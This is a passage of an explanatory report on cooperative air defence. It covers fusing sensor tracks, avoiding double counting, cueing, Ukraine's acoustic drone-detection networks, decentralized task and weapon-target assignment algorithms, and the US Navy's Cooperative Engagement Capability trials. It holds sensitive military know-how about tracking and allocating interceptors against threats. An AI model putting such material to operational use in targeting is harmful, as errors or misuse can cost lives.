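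The precisions add up to 0.0125, which corresponds to a variance of 80 and a standard deviation of about 8.9 metres. Adding B reduces the standard deviation only from 10 to 8.9 metres because B is much less accurate than A. A second sensor as accurate as A would reduce it to 7.1 metres.

A Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, repeats this calculation with each new reading. It moves the old estimate forward to the present, increases its variance because the aircraft may have turned, and combines it with the reading in the same way. The weights are accurate only if the stated errors are. If rain blurs a camera, its readings differ from the predictions by more than expected. Gammelli and colleagues describe software that detects this, raises the camera's stated error and gives the radar more weight until the rain stops.

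Sensors help each other most when they are accurate in different directions. According to Bath, a radar can easily measure range to within 20 feet, but no antenna that fits on a ship or aircraft can measure direction as precisely. The region where the target probably lies is therefore thin along the line of sight and wide across it. If two radars look from different angles, their regions overlap in a small area, which can reduce the error by a factor of ten or more. For the same reason, it helps to combine the base's radar, which measures range accurately, with a camera that gives an accurate direction.

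Bath also compared combining measurements with combining finished tracks. When an aircraft turns, its track lags behind it until enough new readings arrive. Two similar radars that pool their measurements double the update rate, which cuts the lag to a quarter. If they combine finished tracks instead, each track keeps its original lag. The two methods perform about equally well for an object coasting above the atmosphere, which cannot turn.

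Sending measurements can use less data-link capacity than sending tracks. Bath counted 6 numbers for a three-dimensional measurement with its errors, and 33 for a track with a full description of its errors. Link 11 and Link 16 keep their track messages short by replacing almost all of the error description with a single quality score.

### Counting the same report twice

The averaging rule assumes that each report contains new information. Suppose a third platform receives A's report and passes it on to the base as part of its own estimate, without identifying the source. The base then counts A's report twice. The precisions add up to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, so the estimate moves to 101.3 metres and the stated error falls to about 6.7 metres. But the base has no new information, and its real error has grown slightly, from 8.9 to 9.2 metres, because A's reading now has too much weight.

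The gap between the stated error and the real error widens each time the base counts the same report again. If it counts A's reading ten times, the stated error is 3.1 metres but the real error is 9.8 metres. A tracker that uses the lower figure sets its gate too narrow. When a sensor accurate to 3 metres then observes the same aircraft, the tracker rejects more than a quarter of that sensor's correct readings instead of the intended 1%, and the rejected readings may start a dual track.

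In a network without a central node, each platform merges the reports it receives and passes the result on, so the same reading can arrive by several routes inside different estimates and may be counted more than once. Researchers call this rumour propagation, because a person who hears the same rumour from three friends may take it for three confirmations. A central computer can avoid the problem if every sensor sends each measurement once, straight to the centre.

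To avoid counting the same measurement twice, platforms could attach to each estimate a record of every measurement that went into it. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls this cumbersome in large networks, and *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes that removing the shared information usually takes heavy computation. A network with only one route between any two platforms would avoid double counting, but losing one platform could split it. The older naval links let only one ship report each aircraft, which prevents double counting but discards what the other ships measured.

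Platforms can also send only what is new. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, two drones and a ground station start from the same estimate of a target. Each drone sends the change its own measurements made to that estimate, and the station adds the changes. The result is exactly what the station would have calculated from the raw measurements. Without a station, neighbours can average their changes repeatedly until all hold the same figure, then multiply it by the number of platforms. With A and B, the average precision is 0.00625, and twice that is the correct 0.0125. Every platform must know how many others are taking part, which is hard to guarantee when drones crash or lose their radio link.

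Errors in different platforms' reports can be related even if no report has returned to the platform that sent it. If two platforms track an aircraft with motion models that assume straight flight, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction when it turns. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a study of drones that track objects at sea, lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations, common motion models and relayed information as causes of related errors. The strength of their combined effect is usually unknown to the platforms.

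### Covariance intersection

In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann published a method that is safe whatever the relation between the errors. Covariance intersection averages the precisions instead of adding them:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

P₁ and P₂ are the covariance matrices of the two estimates, P is the matrix of the result, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. The computer chooses ω to minimize the resulting error, and uses the same weights to combine the positions x₁ and x₂: x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂).

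In one dimension, covariance intersection keeps the estimate with the smaller variance. For A and B, the error is smallest at ω = 1, which gives A's estimate of 100 metres with a standard deviation of 10. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Adding their precisions would halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1 because the two estimates might be copies of each other.

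In two dimensions, the method can produce an estimate with less total variance than either input. Suppose one platform's estimate has a variance of 100 east–west and 400 north–south, and another's has 400 and 100. With ω = 0.5, the precision on each axis is 0.5/100 + 0.5/400 = 0.00625, so the variance is 160. Assuming the two estimates are independent would give a variance of 80 on each axis.

Both calculations put the aircraft in the same place, because on each axis they give the better estimate 80% of the weight, but they state different errors. If the two platforms' errors are unrelated, the true variance is 80. If the errors always rise and fall together, it is 0.8² × 100 + 0.2² × 400 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 × 20 = 144. Covariance intersection's cautious figure of 160 covers both cases, while 80 may be far too low. This holds only if the errors stated for the two inputs are not already too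 small. Covariance intersection cannot correct an estimate that has counted a report twice or has an unnoticed bias.

If the errors really are unrelated, this caution makes the stated standard deviation 12.6 metres when the real one is 8.9. If a launcher needs a track accurate to 10 metres, the crew would have to wait for more data even though the track was already good enough. The overstated error also widens the gate, so more readings from other aircraft fall inside it.

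Several researchers have tried to reduce this excess caution. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) presents a less cautious rule that did better in simulations of robots measuring their positions relative to each other. The 2023 study of decentralized estimation uses the known structure of the problem to rule out some possible relations between the errors. Gammelli and colleagues sketch a compromise for a road junction, in which cars and a roadside unit normally send only their new information and switch to covariance intersection when the network is congested. A military network could work the same way, since its platforms are most likely to lose track of where data came from when the radio links are poor.

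### Starting and dropping tracks

A single echo may be a bird, a wave or noise in the receiver. A tracker therefore starts with a tentative track and confirms it only after enough matching readings within a set number of scans. If a confirmed track gets no reading, the tracker moves it forward along its predicted path, increases its stated error and deletes it if no reading arrives within a set time. If that time is too short, the track breaks whenever an aircraft passes behind a hill, but if it is too long, the display keeps showing aircraft that have gone.

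Operators once did all of this by hand. During the Vietnam War, APL put recording equipment on US destroyers to find out how well operators tracked targets on radar screens (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005, *Detection Systems Information Fusion*). They could follow only a limited number at once, so APL developed automatic tracking in the 1970s. In 2005 operators aboard early-warning aircraft still maintained tracks through gaps in the data, using their knowledge of what a particular target was likely to do, and people still made most decisions about identity.

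A rate of false tracks that one platform can tolerate may be too high for a network. Suppose the base's radar starts a tentative track at every unexplained echo and confirms it if at least two of the next four scans show an echo in the right place. If false echoes appear there in 5% of scans, about 1.4% of the tentative tracks started by false echoes are confirmed. If the base adds a second radar with the same error rate, pools the echoes and keeps the same rule, false echoes start twice as many tentative tracks. The chance of a false echo in the right place also rises to almost 10% per scan, so about 5% of those tracks are confirmed, and the base ends up with about seven times as many false tracks as before.

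Sharing only confirmed tracks avoids that multiplication, but the false ones still add up. If each of 20 platforms produces one false track an hour, a new one appears on every screen every three minutes. Bath and Miller list wasted engagements among the consequences, and the base has a limited number of interceptors. The network therefore needs a stricter rule for starting tracks than a lone radar does. It can also show users how reliable each source is. *Systems-of-Systems Engineering in Air and Missile Defense* (Sommerer, Guevara and colleagues, 2012) describes a common design for US forces in which the data for a composite track include the average time between false tracks.

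### How one sensor cues another

A sensor needs less evidence to continue a track than to start one. So once one platform has a track, another can search the predicted position with a lower detection threshold and pick up echoes it would otherwise ignore. A radar that can steer its energy can also concentrate it there. Engineers call this cueing, and it lets a sensor contribute measurements on a target it might not have found alone.

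At the base, a camera with a five-degree field of view needs 72 looks to search the whole horizon. If the microphones narrow the direction to ten degrees, two looks are enough. But a drone crossing at 180 kilometres an hour, three kilometres away, moves through about eight degrees before its sound reaches the microphones. The camera has to search further ahead, so about four looks is more realistic.

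Cueing can also make a false track look real. A lower threshold lets through more false echoes at the spot where the first sensor reported something, and the tracker may mistake one of them for confirmation. The tracker should give a cued detection less weight than an independent one as evidence that the object exists.

Some operational systems already use software to direct sensors in this way. Johns Hopkins APL says its Precision Engagement of Moving Targets program combines data from many kinds of sensors and uses the result to decide where they should look next. The laboratory says the US Navy has used the program in operations since 2020 and the Army and Air Force since 2023, but it does not say how accurate the program is.

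### Acoustic networks in Ukraine

The largest recent test of many cheap sensors is in Ukraine, which uses microphones to detect Russian attack drones that fly too low for many radars. An acoustic sensor with several microphones finds the direction of a sound from the small differences in when it reaches each microphone. For two microphones a distance d apart, the angle θ between the line joining them and the direction of the source is given by cos θ = cΔt/d, where c is the speed of sound and Δt is the delay. With microphones one metre apart, a delay of 1.46 milliseconds corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. As Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles* explains, one such sensor gives a direction but not a precise location. Two or more sensors can locate the source where their directions cross.

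The best-known network, Sky Fortress, began after Russia started launching Shahed drones in the autumn of 2022. *Ukraine builds low-cost Sky Fortress to detect Russian Shahed drones* (Shevko, 2025) describes microphones on six-foot poles, connected to mobile phones that send the data to a central system. A central system makes it easier to avoid counting the same drone twice, but it is also a single point of failure, whereas the sensors are easy to replace.

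Reports of the network's size vary. Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) gave almost 10,000 sensors, and Shevko gave 9,500 a year later. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026) gave about 14,000. That paper comes from NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine, and draws on press reports. An engineer at the company told UNITED24 Media that NATO had committed money for another 15,000 sensors of a newer type.

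The cost is also uncertain. NSATU puts it at $400 to $1,000 per sensor and less than $5 million for a network of 9,500. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* said that Ukraine covers the airspace below 1,000 metres across the whole country for less than 50 million euros ($54 million). The larger sum may include more than the sensors, but it would still buy only about five to thirteen Patriot interceptors, which NSATU prices at $4 to $10 million each.

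The microphones mainly cue other parts of the defence. The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones* reports that they give conventional air defences early warning and help send mobile teams to meet the drones. The teams use tablets to see where the drones are, then shoot at them.

NSATU cites one attack in which the defenders intercepted 80 of 84 drones. This measures how well the whole defence worked. Radars may have found some of the 80, and the microphones may have heard the four that got through. To judge the microphone network alone, we would need to know how many drones it missed and how often it raised false alarms, and neither figure is public.

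Sound also has limits that more microphones may not overcome. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past some of...*, reports a warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that Russia's jet-powered drones may be too quiet at the end of their flight for some of the microphones to hear. Ukraine therefore also uses airborne and ground radars, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Lithuania is deploying a pilot version of Sky Fortress that, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026), can detect low-flying drones by their sound or by their radio signals. One method may catch a drone that the other misses, such as one that glides in with its engine off but is still transmitting.

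## How do the machines divide the work without a person assigning it?

Machines that share a list of tracks still need a way to decide which drone should watch which object and which launcher should fire at which threat. Software can do this in three ways. A central computer can collect everyone's data and assign all the tasks. Each platform can run the same calculation on the same data, work out the whole plan, and carry out its own part. Or the platforms can bid for tasks and exchange messages until they agree which of them has won each one. In every case, people decide beforehand what counts as a task and how the software should value it.

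### One planner or many

Central planning is the easiest design to get right because one computer has all the data. But every platform must be able to reach that computer, and new plans stop if it fails. Computing time used to be another objection. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching 200 weapons to 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes with the problem in its basic form. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) rewrites the problem so that a laptop can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets, and solves in seconds problems that used to take hours. A small base is therefore unlikely to run short of computing power. The reasons for spreading the decision over many platforms are unreliable radio links and the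 risk of losing the central computer, which was also McNally's reason for putting a computer on every large warship.

If every drone runs the same calculation, the group doesn't depend on a central controller that could be lost, and no drone has to announce its choice because the others have already worked it out. This depends on all of them having the same data. Suppose drone 2 has moved, but drone 1 still has drone 2's old position. Drone 1 may calculate that it should watch the bridge and drone 2 the road, while drone 2 calculates the opposite. Either plan would cover both places, but because each drone follows its own, both fly to the bridge and leave the road unwatched.

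The platforms can also choose in a fixed order. In *A T-Step Ahead Optimal Target Detection Algorithm*, Krishna, Hexmoor and Sogani simulated mobile sensors guarding a rectangular zone. The sensor that expected the most detections kept its planned route. The others reduced the value of places that a higher-ranked sensor would already cover, then planned again. This avoids most of the overlap with little computation. Although the top-ranked sensor gets its best route, the combined routes may not be the best for the team.

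### Bidding for four areas

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) for fleets of autonomous vehicles, and most later work on bidding builds on it. A bundle is the list of tasks one vehicle plans to carry out.

Suppose the base wants three camera drones to check four areas along a straight road. The drones fly one kilometre a minute, and each may take up to two areas. An area is worth 20 points, minus one point for every minute that passes before a drone arrives. If each drone flew straight to each area, it would score:

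| | Area A (km 1) | Area B (km 6) | Area C (km 11) | Area D (km 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 (at km 0) | 19 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Drone 2 (at km 3) | 18 | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| Drone 3 (at km 12) | 9 | 14 | 19 | 17 |

Each drone first builds a bundle on its own. It takes the area with the highest score, then adds the area that would raise its total the most given the route it already has. Its bid for each area is the amount that area adds to its total. Drone 1 bids 19 for A and 14 for B. Drone 2 also takes A first, bidding 18. It would then reach B after seven minutes instead of three, so it bids only 13 for B. Drone 3 bids 19 for C and 15 for D, which it would reach two minutes later than if it flew there directly.

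The drones then exchange the highest bid so far for each area, which drone made it, and how recent the news from each drone is, so that old information doesn't overwrite new. Drone 1 has outbid drone 2 for both A and B, so drone 2 drops both. Under CBBA, a drone that loses a task also gives up every task it added after that one, so drone 2 would have had to drop B even if its bid of 13 had been the highest. It calculated that bid on the assumption that it would be coming from A.

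Drone 2 now bids again with an empty bundle. Without the detour to A, area B is worth 17 points to it, which beats drone 1's 14. After the next exchange, drone 1 drops B and keeps A. No drone can beat the remaining bids, so the bidding ends. Drone 1 goes to A, drone 2 to B, and drone 3 to C and then D. The total is 70 points, and in this case no other division scores higher.

### What CBBA guarantees

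Choi and colleagues proved that the bidding ends with at most one drone assigned to each task, and that the total score is at least half of the best possible. The total can fall well short of the best because each drone takes its highest-scoring task first. Suppose each drone can take one area. Drone 1 could score 10 at A or 9 at B, and drone 2 could score 9 at A but can't reach B. Drone 1 wins A, and the team scores 10. If drone 1 had gone to B and drone 2 to A, the team would have scored 18.

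The proof requires diminishing marginal gain, meaning that a drone's bid for a task must never rise because of other tasks it has already taken. Scoring by arrival time meets this condition in the example, since an extra stop can only delay a drone. Scoring by fuel may break it, because a drone already flying to C takes little extra fuel to visit D next door, so its bid for D goes up. The drones may then keep outbidding each other without settling on an assignment. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) addresses this problem in satellites that divide observations among themselves. Their scores don't meet the condition, so the software adjusts the bids before sending them.

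The messages also have to reach the other drones, directly or by relay. The guarantee of at least half the best score holds only if the drones' information about the tasks is accurate. If it isn't, the drones still agree on who does what, but they may choose badly. Bidding has an advantage here over having every drone run the same calculation, because the drones have to agree only on the bids, not on all the data behind them.

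Bidding on one task at a time also ignores which tasks are close together. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks. When the aim was to minimise the team's total travel, the median result was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best possible than CBBA's, and the robots agreed in fewer rounds.

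### Assigning defenders to threats

An interceptor can miss, so a defender may want to send two at the same threat. Operations researchers have studied this since the 1950s as the weapon–target assignment problem. In the standard form given by Pytlak and colleagues, the aim is to minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

Vⱼ is the value of threat j, which for a defender is roughly the harm it would do if it got through. pᵢⱼ is the chance that defender i destroys threat j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if defender i is assigned to threat j and 0 otherwise. Each defender takes exactly one threat. The product Π is the chance that a threat survives all the defenders assigned to it, assuming that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Σ adds up the expected harm from all the threats.

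In an example with three defenders and three equally dangerous threats (V = 1), each shot has a 0.7 chance of success. If each defender fires at a different threat, every threat has a 0.3 chance of surviving, so 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 threats get through on average. If all three defenders fire at the same threat, its chance of surviving is 0.3³ = 0.027, but the other two are untouched, so about 2.03 get through on average.

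If each defender picks one of the three threats at random, it chooses a particular threat a third of the time, so its chance of destroying that threat is 0.7/3, or about 0.233. Each threat has a 0.767³ = 0.451 chance of surviving all three defenders, so about 1.35 threats get through on average. The defenders choose three different threats only 22% of the time.

Coordination therefore lets a third fewer threats through than random choice does. Better interceptors could hardly make up the difference, since defenders choosing at random would each need a 99% chance of success to bring the number getting through down to 0.9. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because even crews with no radio could do better by agreeing beforehand that each would take the threat nearest its own side.

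The best assignment changes if one threat matters more than the others. Suppose a cruise missile has a value of 5 and two small drones have a value of 1 each. With one defender on each threat, the expected loss is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. With two defenders on the missile and one on a drone, it falls to 5 × 0.09 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.75, so the software would assign no defender to the other drone. Whoever sets the values has in effect decided, perhaps months before the attack, which threats may get through.

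Pytlak and colleagues describe software that estimates how dangerous each object is from its type, course and behaviour. A mistake in that estimate carries over into the assignment. The assignment formula treats every object on the list as hostile and has no term for the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft, so the objects have to be identified first.

The basic formula also assumes that all the defenders fire at once. With two interceptors and one threat, firing both leaves the threat a 0.09 chance of surviving. If there is time to see whether the first interceptor misses before firing the second, the threat's chance of surviving is the same, but the defender uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two. New threats may also appear during an attack. Pytlak and colleagues plan several stages ahead, carry out the first stage and then recalculate with the latest information.

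### Bidding when several defenders can share a threat

CBBA allows only one winner for each task. In the example with the cruise missile, it would put one defender on each threat, and the expected loss would be 2.1 instead of 1.75. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), which had support from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, adapts bidding so that several defenders can be assigned to the same threat. Each defender bids the amount by which its shot would reduce the expected loss, given the assignments made so far.

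The first shot at the missile is worth 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, and a shot at either drone is worth 0.7. The three defenders share their bids and sort them into one list. They accept the highest bid, delete every other bid that involves the same weapon or threat, and move down the list. The first round therefore puts one defender on each threat.

In the second round, the defenders calculate the gain from switching targets. A second shot at the missile reduces the expected loss by 5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.05, while giving up the shot at a drone adds 0.7, so switching gains 0.35. Both defenders assigned to drones make this bid, but only one succeeds because the two bids involve the same threat. A third shot at the missile would reduce the expected loss by only 0.315, so the process stops with an expected loss of 1.75.

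The rule against accepting two bids on the same threat in one round prevents the defenders from counting a gain twice. If both had switched to the missile, each expecting a gain of 0.35, the expected loss would have risen to about 2.14. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the gains from bids on different threats add up, so the defenders can accept many such bids at once.

Mammadov and colleagues simulated 100 random problems with up to 30 targets and 15 platforms, and compared their method with two others. One was a version of Choi and colleagues' auction that allows only one winner per task, which they acknowledge put it at a disadvantage. In most cases their method did as well after one round of messages as the others did after three to six. On problems small enough to check every possible assignment, it came very close to the best one within two rounds.

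The method may be less suited to bad radio conditions than its designers suggest. Each round can finish only when every platform has received bids from all the others, so one silent platform could hold up the whole group. The design also assumes that platforms don't know how many others are taking part, so it is unclear how they would know when all the bids had arrived. The simulations measured performance by the number of communication rounds and did not report what happens when messages are lost. Mammadov and colleagues also call exact central methods impractical for large problems, but Bertsimas and Paskov's result suggests otherwise.

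### What happens when the network splits

Suppose four defenders with one interceptor each face four equal threats, again with a 0.7 chance of success for each shot. When all four can communicate, they assign one interceptor to each threat and let through 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 threats on average. Then a radio relay fails and splits them into two pairs that can't communicate with each other. Both pairs still track all four threats, and the bidding works perfectly within each pair, but both assign their two interceptors to the same two nearest threats. Those two threats now face two interceptors each and the others face none, so 2 × 0.09 + 2 = 2.18 threats get through on average.

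The defenders could agree in advance that each pair will cover its own half of the sky if the link fails. If two threats arrive in each half, the number that get through is again 1.2. But if all four come from one side, the pair there can take only two of them while the other pair holds its fire, and 2.6 get through, which is more than if the pairs had ignored the agreement.

A split can also leave a task with nobody doing it. If one defender claims a threat just before the link fails, the others keep listing that threat as covered, even if the defender's launcher then jams. They could let the claim expire after a few seconds of silence, but if only the defender's radio had failed, two interceptors would go to the same threat. Shortening the time limit leaves fewer gaps but causes more duplicates. For surveillance, duplicates are usually the better mistake, since they only waste some flying.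 A base with few interceptors is less able to accept them, because each duplicate uses up an interceptor it may need for another threat.

Lost messages cause milder versions of the same problems. Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots that had to visit ten known places on a grid in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*. They used a version of CBBA that doesn't require the robots to synchronize their messages, and varied how many tasks a robot could hold in its bundle.

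With perfect communication, raising the bundle limit from one task to twelve cut the team's total travel from 81 steps to 66. The longest single route grew from 23 steps to 34, because a few robots did most of the tasks. When a quarter of all messages were lost at random, total travel rose by 20% to about 97 steps with one-task bundles, and by 65% to about 108 steps with the longest ones. Two-task bundles now gave the lowest total. Lott and Honary suggest that long bundles leave more outdated claims in place when messages go missing.

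A setting chosen on a good test network may be wrong in the field, where designers of military networks should expect jamming. However, the robots were identical, the targets never moved, and each message had the same independent chance of being lost, whereas real interference often blocks many messages in a row.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026), a second simulation study, compared six ways of dividing tasks under 25 communication conditions, including bursts of lost messages and signals that faded with distance. It also tested whether the robots could settle on an assignment before setting off. The version of CBBA it tested became unreliable as communication got worse, and so did two other methods.

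Two methods still produced stable assignments in every condition tested. In one, every robot independently solves the same matching problem. In the other, each robot predicts what its teammates will do and then compares plans with them. This seems to contradict the worry that identical calculations fail when data differ, but only for data about the robots themselves, because every robot knew all ten targets from the start. The simulation did not test cases where some robots are unaware of a target, as could happen in air defence when a hill hides a threat from half the group.

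### Robots that stand between an intruder and its target

A group can also divide up positions instead of tasks. *A Distributed Online Optimization Strategy for Cooperative Robotic Surveillance* (Pichierri, Carnevale and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for robots that protect a target by placing themselves between it and the intruders. Each robot is paired in advance with one intruder and receives noisy measurements of that intruder and the target. It has no information about the other intruders.

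Each defender keeps adjusting its position to reduce a total penalty. The penalty grows if the defender strays from its intruder, if the centre of the team drifts away from the target, if the team scatters, or if two defenders get too close. Another rule keeps each defender between its intruder and the target. A setting from 0 to 1 represents how dangerous an intruder is, and a higher value places the defender closer to that intruder. The defender also uses a Kalman filter to predict where its intruder will be next, so that it doesn't always arrive late.

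Each defender keeps a running estimate of where the centre of the team is and averages it with its neighbours' estimates. It uses a second running average to estimate how its own movement affects the rest of the team. Sharing both takes only six numbers per message, or 24 bytes if each number takes four. Links between defenders can drop out and return, as long as the links active over any short period together connect the whole group.

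Pichierri and colleagues tested the protection task only in simulation, with three defenders and three stationary intruders. They then flew three palm-sized quadrotors as defenders of a basket in a game modelled on basketball, against simulated attackers that followed preset paths. The flights show that the method can run on real aircraft over Wi-Fi, but no intruder tried to get around the defence. The method also does not decide which defender should take which intruder, so a larger group would still need bidding or a central planner to pair them.

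### Learned coordination

In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) used it to train a team of drones to catch another drone in nets hung beneath them. Nobody wrote a rule for dividing the work. Instead, all the pursuers received a reward when any one of them made the catch, and a large penalty if two of them collided. With milder collision penalties, the drones had been slower to learn to spread out.

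Gavin and Bronz trained the pursuers and the evader against each other. Half of the training rounds used older versions of the opponent, chosen more often if they were hard to beat, because training only against the latest version could have left each side unable to beat earlier ones. During training, a second neural network estimated how well the team was doing, using complete information about both sides. Training took 10 billion simulated steps and about five and a half hours on one desktop computer. In flight, each drone uses only its own copy of the control network and its own observations.

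The trained pursuers did better than conventional pursuit methods, and Gavin and Bronz describe cooperative tactics that emerged without anyone programming them. These results come from a simulator, under conditions that favoured the pursuers. The arena had no obstacles, the evader was confined to a small space in the middle, and every drone knew the exact position and velocity of all the others. On a real base, sensors would have to supply that information, with errors and delays. An operator can look up which drone won each task in an auction and at what bid, but a learned policy produces no such record, so the operator has only the drones' movements to go by.

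Learning can also be limited to setting priorities. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trains software to choose which incoming drone to intercept first, using a simulation with several types of drone, uncertain observations, interceptions that can fail, and zones that would suffer different amounts of damage. This keeps the learned part separate from flight control, and an operator could compare each recommendation with the one from the assignment formula.

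The 2025 study mentions work from 2022 in which quadrotor teams learned in simulation to fly in formation and chase opponents, and the learned policies then worked on real aircraft without further training. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports fast interception in both simulation and real flights, but it had only one pursuer and one evader, so it did not test how machines divide work.

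## What has cooperative air defence achieved in tests and in service?

Most of the evidence on how machines divide their work comes from simulations. Among systems tested with missiles fired from ships at sea, the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) has the longest public record. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) conceived it in the early 1970s and took part in the first sea trial of a prototype in 1990. CEC reached full operational capability in 2005. APL's own accounts of the 1990s trials are almost entirely favourable, but the Pentagon's independent testers still lack the data to judge the versions now at sea.

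### The same picture on every ship

*The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (APL, 1995) explains that each ship sends the others its radars' unfiltered readings of range, bearing and elevation, not finished tracks. Every ship then combines all the readings using the same calculation, so they all produce identical composite tracks with identical track numbers.

If the group loses a ship, it loses that ship's sensors, but the remaining ships still have the whole picture. However, each ship needs enough computing power to process the whole group's data. In the mid-1990s that took 30 microprocessors, and a complete shipboard unit weighed about 9,000 pounds (4,100 kilograms). The Navy's carrier-based radar aircraft, the E-2C, could carry a unit of at most 550 pounds (250 kilograms), so it could not be equipped until there was a smaller version.

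The ships also share identifications. An operator on one designated ship enters a set of rules, and the software on every ship applies them to each track's speed, its IFF replies and its position relative to borders and airways. This stops two ships from giving the same aircraft different labels. But if a rule is wrong, every ship gets the same wrong label, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A ship can also track an aircraft accurately and still misidentify it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter.

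### A network without a network operator

CEC's radio antennas form narrow beams, which carry a lot of data and resist interference. But each antenna can send to or receive from only one other unit at a time, so the ships need a timetable. To set up the network, an operator on the control ship selects "net start". The ship's antenna sweeps its beam and sends queries while the other ships sweep theirs to listen and reply. Ships that have joined then help find others beyond the control ship's horizon.

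From then on, each ship calculates the timetable for itself. Caesium clocks, synchronised to within microseconds, ensure the sender and receiver point at each other at the right moment. Six units form 15 pairs, three of which can connect at once. If all six units are within reach of each other, five time slots are enough for every pair to connect once, or ten if data has to flow both ways. Each slot lasts a small fraction of a second.

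When a connection fails, the ships report the failure to one another, and each works out the same new timetable and sends data around the failed connection. A ship that didn't receive the report would presumably keep to the old timetable. APL reports that the network needed no extra crew and that the existing operators had less work during evaluations at sea.

### From a track to a shot

CEC has three main functions. The first, composite tracking, makes the other two possible.

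The second is cueing. If the network has a track of a missile that one ship's radar hasn't found, and the missile meets that ship's criteria for a threat, the ship's computer directs the radar to the missile's position. When the track includes data from at least one very accurate radar, a radar with an electronically steered beam can pick up the missile in a single look, and a rotating radar can do it in one sweep instead of several. APL added further filtering to keep false tracks off the network.

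The third function is engagement on remote data. The Navy's Standard Missile-2 (SM-2) follows radio instructions from the ship for most of its flight. Near the end, the ship illuminates the target with a radar beam, and the missile homes on the reflection. With CEC, the firing ship can steer both the missile and the beam using another ship's radar data, even if its own radar never detects the target. But it still has to illuminate the target itself, so the target can't be below its horizon.

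### The 1994 trials

In 1994 the Navy dedicated a whole carrier battle group to a test for the first time. The five ships were the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower, the Aegis cruisers Anzio and Cape St. George, the destroyer Kidd and the amphibious ship Wasp. They had four types of combat system between them. A US Customs Service P-3 aircraft relayed data, although CEC did not yet use the aircraft's radar.

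The group first practised tracking off Virginia, in one of the busiest air corridors in the United States, where military flights from nearby bases added to the traffic. Some scenarios included heavy radar jamming. According to APL, every ship built the same picture, and the group kept track of targets behind the jamming because its radars observed them from different places. The network also kept working under jamming.

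In June, at a range near Puerto Rico, the ships fired missiles at drones, most of which flew just above the sea. In some of the firings, data from other ships cued the radar of a ship with short-range Sea Sparrow missiles. The ship could then fire as soon as the drone came within the missile's range, which left time for a second shot if needed.

The testers made the first engagement on remote data easy by using a high-flying target. They stopped the firing cruiser from reporting its own radar data so that it had to use the other cruiser's. (In the text, Anzio fired using Cape St. George's data, but a picture caption reverses the roles.) Much harder scenarios followed, and the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets in "almost all cases". APL gives no count of shots or misses, so the phrase could mean nine out of ten or nineteen out of twenty.

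The first ship to detect a test ballistic missile also cued the others within seconds, and the group kept a single track on the missile until it fell into the sea. The ships then deployed to the Mediterranean for five months, where they ran CEC for many hours. They had to switch to another mode for normal operations because the Navy had certified CEC only for tests.

### Mountain Top

The 1994 trials did not overcome the limit set by the horizon. To hit a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, a ship needs another platform to track and illuminate the target. An aircraft could do both, but the available radars were too heavy to fly, so in January and February 1996 the Navy put them on a mountain in Hawaii, 3,800 feet (1,158 metres) above sea level. Zinger and Krill, who had both held senior posts in APL's work on CEC, describe the demonstration in *Mountain Top* (1997).

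According to the horizon formula, a radar 15 metres above the water can detect a target flying at 10 metres from about 29 kilometres away, while a radar on the mountain can detect it from about 153 kilometres.

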